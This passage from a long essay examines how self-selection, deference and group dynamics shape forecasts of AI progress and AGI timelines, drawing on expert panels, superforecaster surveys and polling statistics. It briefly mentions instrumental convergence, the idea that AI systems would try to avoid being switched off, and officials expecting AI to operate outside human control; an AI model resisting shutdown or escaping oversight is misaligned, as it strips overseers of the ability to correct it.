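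This is useful evidence about a bias many readers would suspect. If everyone with ties to effective altruism had forecast faster progress than the panel's median, cutting their share from 28% to 12% would have moved the median from the 69th percentile of the other experts' forecasts to the 57th. Experts disagreed widely enough on these questions for that shift to be visible. The respondents with those ties therefore probably did not all fall on the same side of the median, unless the extra weight on lab staff cancelled the effect.

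Raking can't correct for anything the institute did not measure. It gives extra weight to the few lab employees who joined so that they also represent those who refused. If the people who knew most about unreleased models refused, giving their colleagues extra weight does not add the missing knowledge.

### Small differences between the groups in 2025

The first three surveys produced 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Experts expected more progress than the public in 71% of them and less in 21%. Experts and superforecasters were much closer, with no statistically significant difference in 69% of the forecasts. When they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. The main exception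 was medicine, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040 and experts expected 25%.

The four kinds of expert gave very similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 7.8% were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce. If people went into the AI industry mainly because they expected rapid progress, industry staff should have given higher forecasts than economists did.

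That result offers only limited reassurance. With about 70 people in each group, a comparison would miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation around half the time. Many of the economists also study technology or AI, so they had chosen the subject too. Only 3.5% of the people on the industry group's list accepted, the lowest rate of any group, and the rest might have answered differently.

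### The superforecasters in spring 2026

By the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the superforecasters no longer looked like the more cautious group. The table gives the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
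| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

AGI here meant a commercial system that could outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and the dates in the table assume that it does. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the experts' median to the late 2050s. Either date is far later than the Metaculus median, which was February 2033 as of June 2026, although the definitions differ.

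The experts' two forecasts about software tasks are hard to reconcile. They expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' forecast was the middle of 2030. That would require each doubling after 2026 to take nearly three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to about 15 months per doubling. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect progress to stall, but some may have given a distant year without working out what it implied.

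### Changed minds or changed membership?

A panel can separate the two because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Only one question in the eighth survey repeated an earlier one, so the superforecasters' earlier dates for AGI can't be compared with anything they said in 2025. The repeated question concerned AI's effect on society by 2040, rated on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

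Between the first and eighth surveys, 264 experts and superforecasters answered this question twice. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so new members can't have caused either change. The gap between the groups roughly halved, but the experts still expected slightly more from AI.

About three quarters of respondents stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. These increases and decreases partly offset each other in the average. Departures may also have affected the result, since about a third of the experts and superforecasters from the first three surveys were not among the 264. Even if none of those missing had changed their minds, the average would still have risen by about two thirds as much.

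### Forecasts and outcomes

Todd compared the panel's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is not an outside judge, since he joined the panel in August 2025 and co-founded 80,000 Hours, which is part of the effective altruism community. His finding that nearly everyone was too cautious also supports the case for early AGI that he had made in March 2025. But he published his own errors, and readers can check several of his figures against the institute's reports.

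| Measure | Panel's median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts 75%, public 50%, by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task at 80% success | About 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

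The panel greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early, and only 23% of them had expected a score of 90% or more by that year. Todd's figure of 40% for the end of 2025 agrees with the 40.7% in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel, yet he forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. Volunteers in the AI Digest survey had given a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, more than six months before Todd joined the panel. They were partly lucky, but recruiting by criteria clearly did not give the panel an advantage over enthusiasts on this benchmark.

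Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% at the end of 2025, is harder to confirm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and four earlier models had each solved one. Eight correct answers would make 53%, so Todd may be using a later result. A test this small is weak evidence of how much better one model is than another. But the forecast was about the recorded score, and by either figure AI reached the experts' forecast for 2030 within weeks.

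The forecasts for software tasks were less wrong than Todd suggests. He writes that in April AI had already reached three hours, the task length most people expected by the end of the year. METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes, published on 8 May, passed the public's forecast but fell just short of those of the experts and superforecasters. Even so, the experts and superforecasters had left very little room for progress in the remaining seven months.

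Another of Todd's examples mostly reflects a bad starting figure. He reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7%. The institute had told them that the level in November 2024 was about 2%, but the researchers who made that estimate later revised it to a range centred on 4.1%. Forecasters thus expected use to double, but it grew by only about 40%.

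Most of the panel's deadlines have not passed yet, which makes the forecasters look too cautious, as it did in the early results on Metaculus. This bias can explain why the misses in the table are all in the same direction. It does not easily explain their size, because AI should rarely reach a well-calibrated group's five-year forecast in about a year. Todd also agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as they correctly expected.

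Todd traces his own errors to two causes that probably affected others. Neither depends on a person's reasons for joining a panel. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he thought in percentage points. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects another two points will forecast a score that is far too low.

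### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute's data only weakly support Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters. In 2025 the superforecasters tended to expect less progress than the experts, as they had in the 2022 tournament, where the institute found that they underestimated AI most. But the gap between the groups was usually small compared with either group's error. By spring 2026 the superforecasters' median for software tasks was slightly higher than the experts', so correcting every superforecaster's AI forecast upwards by a fixed amount would be a mistake.

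Company leaders are harder to compare because they made public statements instead of answering the panel's questions. In December 2024, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years. An average of such claims depends heavily on which ones a writer collects. Todd judged the leaders only a little too optimistic, but he was assessing what they expected within months, and their dates for AGI remain untested.

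The panel's second survey asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In their written explanations, many of those who gave high probabilities cited Hassabis. He had said in January 2025 that the company he leads, working with mathematicians, was 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the claim or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

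OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes came 20 months after Hassabis spoke. He was wrong about which company would do it and a little early, but his forecast was much closer than those of the experts who discounted him. He had a commercial reason to sound confident, and he also knew about work that outsiders had not seen. Some of the low forecasts were instead based on the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Many sceptical respondents thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible whatever AI could do.

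### Questions about what the panel will think

The institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The average answer was 23%, but one of the panel's best-known results presented this as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed how much the two can differ, and credited another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake.

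Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The institute scores this kind of answer by squared error, so their best answer is the average of the two outcomes:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would have to think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. Many respondents probably ignored the wording and gave their own probability, as one superforecaster admitted doing. Nobody can tell how many did, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

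The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the design. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas it can score a question about the panel's votes. Karger added that the format separates a stubborn person's own opinion from their forecast of what their peers will conclude. He also argued that the error did not affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted much of this, but replied that one number can't show both what a person expects of AI and how much they trust the panel. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that the institute could score.

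Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so respondents who expected less had no option that matched their view. This forced choice hides the most sceptical views, regardless of who is on the panel.

Good Judgment, which helped to supply the panel's superforecasters, made a similar complaint about the fifth survey, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the institute's short summary left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the reputation of human forecasters, but readers are much more likely to see a summary than the full report.

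For both AGI dates, 2050 and 2047, the institute asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. The heading of its summary, however, describes 2050 as the date by which experts expect AGI. Once AGI is developed, a majority of the panel could take years to accept that it exists. The date of majority agreement would also move later if the members most impressed by AI left the panel, even without any change in AI.

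## How enthusiast and sceptic groups form and reason

Membership changes far more in informal communities than in a paid group such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In both sceptic and enthusiast communities, members also read each other's forecasts, hire each other and compete for the same grants.

### Joining and leaving

People rarely join a field in one step. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), a sociological study, opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, moves on to online forums, chooses a career in reducing risks from AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company. A student who isn't convinced can stop at any stage, so even weak filters compound. Suppose that half of the students who start are convinced that advanced AI is near, and that they are 1.5 times as likely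 as the others to continue at each of four stages. By the end, they outnumber the others by about five to one.

Departures can have a similar effect. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared a group that loses its doubters to a cloud of trapped atoms. The fastest atoms escape with more than their share of the energy, which leaves the rest colder. When a prophecy fails or a scandal breaks, the first members to leave are probably the moderates, who had been restraining everyone else.

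Suppose five people expect AGI in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2058, an average of 2039. If the person who expects it in 2058 leaves, the average drops to about 2034 without anyone revising a forecast. Yudkowsky added a second step, in which the people who remain hear fewer counterarguments and become more extreme themselves.

The first step is simple arithmetic and happens whenever the people who leave have more doubts than those who stay, even if everyone is rational. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example* noted that Russell Hardin had proposed the same mechanism earlier, in a book that explains apparently irrational behaviour as rational choice.

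The evidence for the second step is weaker. Yudkowsky relied on anecdotes, such as one about a mailing list that became more left-wing after a small faction insulted its libertarians until most of them quit or stopped posting. He also drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. In 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the group had in fact soon broken up and that its leader had recanted.

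There seems to be no good record of who leaves AI safety groups and what they expected of AI when they left. Departures could also make sceptical groups more sceptical. A university department loses its most enthusiastic members when they take jobs at AI companies, and forecasting groups lose generalists who decide to work on AI.

Yudkowsky advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified, partly because a loud critic makes milder disagreement look normal. But he also cited the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only once its members stop trying to make their work accessible to outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a similar trade-off, in which researchers worried about AI built their own intellectual ecosystem and so escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

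### Deference

Agreement within a group is weaker evidence if its members got their views from each other. *A potential problem with group epistemics* points out that people often treat others' beliefs as new evidence, even when they have already seen the evidence behind those beliefs.

Suppose Alice and four friends each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. They all read the same report, which should double the odds, so each should now say 67%. If Alice treats her friends' answers as if they came from four more reports, she doubles her odds four more times, to 32 to 1, and says 97%. Her friends may then raise their own estimates because she sounds so sure.

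Copying can also separate a number from its caveats. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey about computer systems with experiences of their own, one participant used 0.1% as the chance of such systems by 2030, a figure from the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long. Sebo and Long had chosen it to be generous to sceptics and had written that the real chance was much higher, so deferring to them made the participant's forecast more sceptical.

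Asking people not to defer to others is one way to find out how much they really agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts to answer from their own understanding as far as possible, and found the field more divided than outsiders might assume.

Deference can divide people even when they all want the truth. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated people who cared only about accuracy but had little information about which sources to trust. People often judge a source by whether its claims fit what they already believe. In the simulations, this habit and communication through a social network each drove people into opposing camps. Each also strengthened the other's effect, and larger networks deepened the division. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, both sides likewise gave the most weight to people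 who resembled them.

### Careers, funding and certainty

Ahmed and colleagues argue that four activities sustain the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. Forecasts of early AGI give people a reason to fund safety research and to make it their career, and the people who enter the field then produce more forecasts. A safety researcher who came to expect AGI in 2080 would have to reconsider how urgent their work was.

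It is hard to tell how much money affects what people believe. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, expanded the community in 2022. If its grants had been keeping AGI forecasts early, those forecasts should have moved later when FTX went bankrupt that November. They moved sharply earlier, but ChatGPT came out in the same month and could have hidden any effect of the bankruptcy. Early forecasts evidently did not depend on that one funder. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community spreads its ideas and did not test whether its forecasts were accurate.

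A person's relationship to a technology can also affect how certain they are about it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers closest to the work had doubts because they knew its weaknesses, and that people committed to rival technologies had even more doubts. The most certain people supported the missile programme and relied on the engineers' results, but did not produce those results themselves.

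Something similar happened with *AI 2027*. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Both forecasters were extremely uncertain, but many of their readers remembered a single year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* also concludes that the hype ran slightly ahead of what people believed.

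National security officials are another group one step removed from AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

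This fits MacKenzie's pattern, but a proper test would compare their certainty with that of AI engineers. Self-selection could also explain it. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the project was a partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, so officials worried about AI may have been keener to take part.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's results do not clearly support MacKenzie's pattern in AI, because its policy specialists and computer scientists made similar forecasts. But groups with similar median forecasts can still differ greatly in how certain they are.

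### How sceptics select themselves

Academic critics of AI safety also have a stake in when AGI is expected to arrive. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) examine the assumptions behind claims of existential risk and argue that speculation about such risks gets in the way of regulating AI's harms. They want attention to shift from the worst possible outcomes to how AI is embedded in society. Researchers who study AI's present harms compete with AI safety researchers for governments' attention, and a distant AGI date helps their case just as an early one helps the case of AI safety researchers.

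Critics also have their own journals and networks. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue on AI and power in the journal *First Monday*. The issue's introduction argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to constrain what mainstream computer science publications can print, according to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Scholars who found the industry's forecasts convincing would probably not have written for that issue.

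The camps also differ in what they know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that AI experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would try to do some of the same things to achieve them, such as avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

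People mostly meet the term by reading about AI safety, which those who are already worried are more likely to do. Familiarity with it therefore partly reflects belonging to the worried group, as well as expertise. People who don't know the arguments might still worry more if they learned them. Field also notes that the online debate is becoming tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist".

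Superforecasters have a strong incentive to be accurate, because they earned the title by being accurate. But they also share a habit of expecting little change, and if they read each other's forecasts on an unfamiliar subject, they could keep that habit even after long discussion.

Other sceptics have built their reputations on doubting AI. Hubert Dreyfus had criticised the field for decades when he refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Conceding that advanced AI was close would have hurt his reputation, just as a company leader who has promised AGI to investors would lose credibility by moving the predicted date thirty years later.

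### The survey of AI safety leaders

The February 2026 survey of the Summit on Existential Security shows how an event can add to selection. According to one commenter, the organisers choose guests partly for their shared ideas, ask them to read memos by some of the best-known proponents of those ideas, and then poll them. The result is presented as the view of "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety. One of the poll's clearest findings was that 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources to go toward the risk of people using AI to seize power. Several widely read memos had argued for this increase.

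The organisers accepted that they had selected guests in this way but thought the memos had less influence. They had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones then ranked below others. They also thought many people had answered before reading the memos, but they didn't have full data on this. Comparing the answers of people who had and had not read the memos would have settled much of the argument.

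Another commenter listed five schools of thought, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee estimated that two or three of the five were decently represented. The commenter suggested judging diversity more strictly, by whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest critics of the consensus.

The guests' estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. They agreed much more closely about when AGI would arrive, and 73% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035.

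People who expected AGI earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). If forecasts have a spread of 10 years, as in the earlier model of who joins, this correlation means that inviting only the most worried tenth would make the average forecast date about four years earlier. The true effect could be larger, because a correlation measured among people who are nearly all worried is usually weaker than the correlation in the wider population.

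### What experts thought their colleagues believed

*Futures with Digital Minds* is a rare test of how well members of a group know each other's views. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people found through research groups, AI organisations, professional contacts and published work on AI consciousness. They asked each person to estimate the chance that digital minds would exist by 2040 and to guess the median answer in their own group.

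| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

AI experts overestimated their colleagues' scepticism, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The forecasters underestimated their colleagues' scepticism, although there were only seven of them. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 34%, while the true medians ranged from 15% to about 50%. Participants may have had a single figure in mind for what experts in general believe, and failed to adjust it for their own group.

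Caviola and Saad suggest several other explanations. Participants may have thought they had special insight, or that other people were too conservative. Professional pressure may keep people from admitting that they expect digital minds soon, so the view seems rarer than it is. Or the people who agreed to take part may have had unusually early dates and not allowed for this. One participant did allow for it, and predicted high answers from digital minds researchers because of self-selection.

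AI experts here underestimated their colleagues' confidence, which suggests that enthusiasts don't always think everyone agrees with them. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the people most worried about AI overestimated other people's estimates of the risk. Even someone in the field can evidently be wrong in either direction about what "everyone in the field" thinks.

There is also some evidence that selection did not make the group's dates much earlier. Participants gave digital minds a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Respondents gave the same date in a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which Caviola and Saad cite, and in a survey of the American public. But Caviola and Saad counted only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. That stricter standard should have made participants' dates later, which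 could have hidden a bias toward early dates.

### Experiments on group judgement

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see each other's answers in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. On two questions the students learned nothing about other people's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. The students earned money only for being close to the truth.

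Seeing other answers made the students' estimates converge but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The estimates shifted so that the truth lay further from their middle, and an outsider would have needed about one more estimate on each side of the middle to enclose it. The students also became more confident.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain this:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

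All three terms are squared distances. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035 and two forecasters had expected it in 2030 and 2050. Their average is 2040, so the group's error is 25. The individual errors are 25 and 225, which average 125, and the diversity is 100. The two then discuss their forecasts and move to 2038 and 2042. The individual errors now average 29 and the diversity is 4, so the group's error is still 25.

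Both forecasters have moved closer to the truth and have some reason to be more confident. But their average forecast is no more accurate than before, and the true date no longer falls between the two forecasts.

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) reached a more encouraging result in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*. In two online experiments, they asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which party loyalty tends to distort answers. Participants could revise their answers after seeing estimates from members of their own party. The like-minded groups became more accurate, and the parties' answers moved closer together. A group that shares a political bias can therefore still benefit from exchanging estimates. Becker and colleagues' explanation is that people with worse first answers tend to revise more, which pulls the average towards the truth.

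Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile such conflicting findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They represented unequal influence with a simple formula, in which *w* runs from 0, where everyone has an equal voice, to 1, where one person decides:

group's answer = *w* × one person's estimate + (1 − *w*) × everyone's average

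In a group of 50 with *w* at one third, that person supplies about 35% of the answer. Giving one person this much influence tended to help when a few first estimates were extremely high, because they would otherwise dominate the average. It tended to do harm when there were no such extreme estimates.

AGI forecasts have a long tail of late dates, so a few influential people might improve a simple average. But most surveys report medians, which already limit the effect of extreme answers. The formula also assumes that the influential person is a random member of the group, but in debates about AI, striking predictions help make people influential.

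Whether discussion improves accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In the experiments in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people answered anonymously, saw other answers and could change their own. Accuracy after the exchange depended strongly on how likely people were to be confident and wrong, and most of the learning was among those who admitted they were undecided. If most participants had been confident that an AI solution to a famous mathematics problem was decades away, discussion would therefore have been unlikely to correct their forecasts.

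Rewards may also encourage copying. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) found in experiments that people paid for their own accuracy conformed more than people paid for their group's accuracy. Forecasting sites that score individuals may have the same effect.

AI forecasters meet some of the conditions under which exchanging views helps, but mainly on short-run questions. Benchmark forecasts resolve within a year or so, which lets people learn whose judgement to trust, but forecasts of when AGI will arrive provide no such feedback. The well-connected enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey did well on the benchmark forecasts.

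It is also unclear whether discussion leads the people who are most wrong to revise their estimates the most. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts halved their estimates of extinction risk while the superforecasters barely changed theirs. Yet the experts' short-run forecasts of AI progress turned out to be more accurate than the superforecasters', although those forecasts were on different questions.

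### Public changes of mind in 2026

When someone changes their mind and loses standing in their group as a result, that is better evidence than another expression of agreement. *Changing Minds* (2026) argues that people respond to evidence fairly well on subjects they aren't emotionally invested in. But when a belief marks membership of a group, giving it up means leaving the group, and the prospect of that loss can outweigh the evidence.

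Many people in AI have changed their forecast dates without that penalty, because everyone around them was changing theirs too. In January 2026, Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to explain why forecasts had swung during 2025. OpenAI's first reasoning models had convinced many people early that year that AGI was close, but by the end of the year their dates were even later than before those models appeared. Wiblin asked whether the cause was mood, confusion or a series of surprising research results, and 80,000 Hours points to several technical reasons. When a whole community changes its forecasts together, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the cause is good evidence or fashion.

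In late 2026, forecasts moved towards earlier dates. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Many of that month's revisions were reactions to METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, so a reader should count that estimate only once, as with the report that Alice and her friends had read.

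In October, Todd admitted that he had underestimated AI. This moved him further in the direction he had already been arguing for, so it probably did little harm to his standing among people who agreed with him.

Dylan Matthews started out further from the effective altruism movement. He attended his first effective altruism conference in 2015 as a journalist who knew the movement mainly for its work on global health, and his conduct there led the organisers to stop putting their events on the record by default. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now gives the people who worried about AI credit for their record. He works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the movement. His new view may have led him to the job, or his colleagues may have strengthened that view, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

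People who publicly change their minds about AI are also a self-selected group. Someone who now thinks superintelligence could be a year away makes a better news story than someone who has added five years to their forecast. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel changed their minds in both directions, but news readers would have heard mostly from those who came to expect more of AI.

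## Methods for correcting a self-selected forecast

Statisticians, pollsters and economists have long worked with answers from people who chose to take part. Some of their corrections estimate what a whole population would have said if everyone had answered. That helps only if the population predicts the future well, and AI researchers as a whole poorly predicted when AI would solve a famous mathematics problem. Other corrections estimate the outcome itself from forecasters' past errors or their guesses about one another.

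### Reweighting

Reweighting gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who are underrepresented in a sample. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) applied it to a poll of 345,858 Xbox users taken in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Of these users, 93% were men and 65% were under 30, compared with 19% of voters who were under 30. Their raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

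The researchers divided voters into 176,256 cells, one for every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. There were only about two respondents per cell, too few to simply average their answers, so the researchers used a regression model that estimates each cell partly from similar ones. The estimate for older women in Ohio, for example, also draws on other women, other older people and other Ohioans. They then weighted each cell by its share of the electorate in the 2008 exit polls. The day before the election, their estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the result.

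This works if the people who answer in each cell resemble those in the same cell who don't. The assumption was reasonable for the Xbox poll because the cells included party, ideology and past vote, which together come close to measuring the opinion in question. Using the same poll, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) showed that most of the apparent swings in support during the campaign came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans answered, and that few voters had changed their minds. An AI survey sent just after the release of an impressive new model could show a false swing for the same reason.

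Surveys of AI researchers usually record profession, country and seniority, but not disposition. The organisers of a survey on AGI timelines, for example, might know which members of the field work at companies and which at universities, but not which lean towards early or late forecasts.

| Group | People in the field | Expected wait | Share who answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff who lean early | 3,000 | 10 years | 30% | 900 |
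| Company staff who lean late | 1,000 | 30 years | 10% | 100 |
| Academics who lean early | 1,500 | 10 years | 15% | 225 |
| Academics who lean late | 4,500 | 30 years | 5% | 225 |

The true average wait is 21 years, but the average answer is 14.5 years. Company staff are 40% of the field and supply 69% of the answers. Their average answer is 12 years and the academics' is 20, so reweighting by profession gives

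0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 20 = 16.8 years

The correction removes 2.3 years of a 6.5-year error. The other 4.2 years remain because, within each profession, people who leaned towards early forecasts were three times as likely to answer. More detailed job categories might not help much, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

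Weighting by disposition would remove the whole error in this example, but it requires knowing how many people in the field have each disposition. Pollsters get the equivalent figure for party from exit polls, but there is no similar poll of AI researchers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel came closest when it weighted by ties to effective altruism, but people with those ties don't all expect AGI early.

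### Meng's formula

How large could the remaining error be? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a survey's average:

error = correlation × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × standard deviation

Here *f* is the share of the population who answered, the standard deviation is the spread of opinion in the population, and the correlation is between people's opinions and whether they answered. To derive the formula, we mark each person in the population 1 if they answered and 0 if they did not. The average opinion among those who answered differs from the population average by the covariance between these marks and people's opinions, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the marks is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so substitution gives the formula. The derivation uses only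 algebra, so the formula holds for any survey in which people report their opinions accurately.

The table applies it to two cases that resemble AI Impacts' survey of conference authors and the AI Digest survey. The correlations and the figure of a million people who could have taken the AI Digest survey are invented.

| | 15% of a population answer | 421 of a million answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed correlation | 0.05 | 0.005 |
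| Error in standard deviations | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Share of answers that say "yes" if half the population would | 56% | 62% |
| Size of a random sample with the same typical error | 71 | 17 |

The smaller correlation produces the larger error because so few people answered. It can also correspond to a considerable difference in response rates. If a yes-or-no question divides the population evenly, the correlation of 0.005 in the second case means that people on one side were 1.6 times as likely to answer as people on the other. The correlation of 0.05 in the first case means response rates of about 17% and 13% on the two sides.

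It is better to convert these errors into years on a logarithmic scale, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In the raw answers that Adamczewski published from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. The middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.6. If people who expect HLMI early were keener to answer, correcting an error of 0.12 standard deviations lengthens the wait by about 12%, so 20 years becomes 22. Correcting an error of 0.24 lengthens it by about 26%, so six years becomes seven and a half.

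More answers do not help unless they come from a much larger share of the population. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in a large 2016 election survey. At that correlation, 2.3 million answers, from 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination were also inaccurate. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* that by May 2021 two very large surveys overestimated vaccination by 14 and 17 percentage points. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with about 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, and one with 2,700 was off by 14%.

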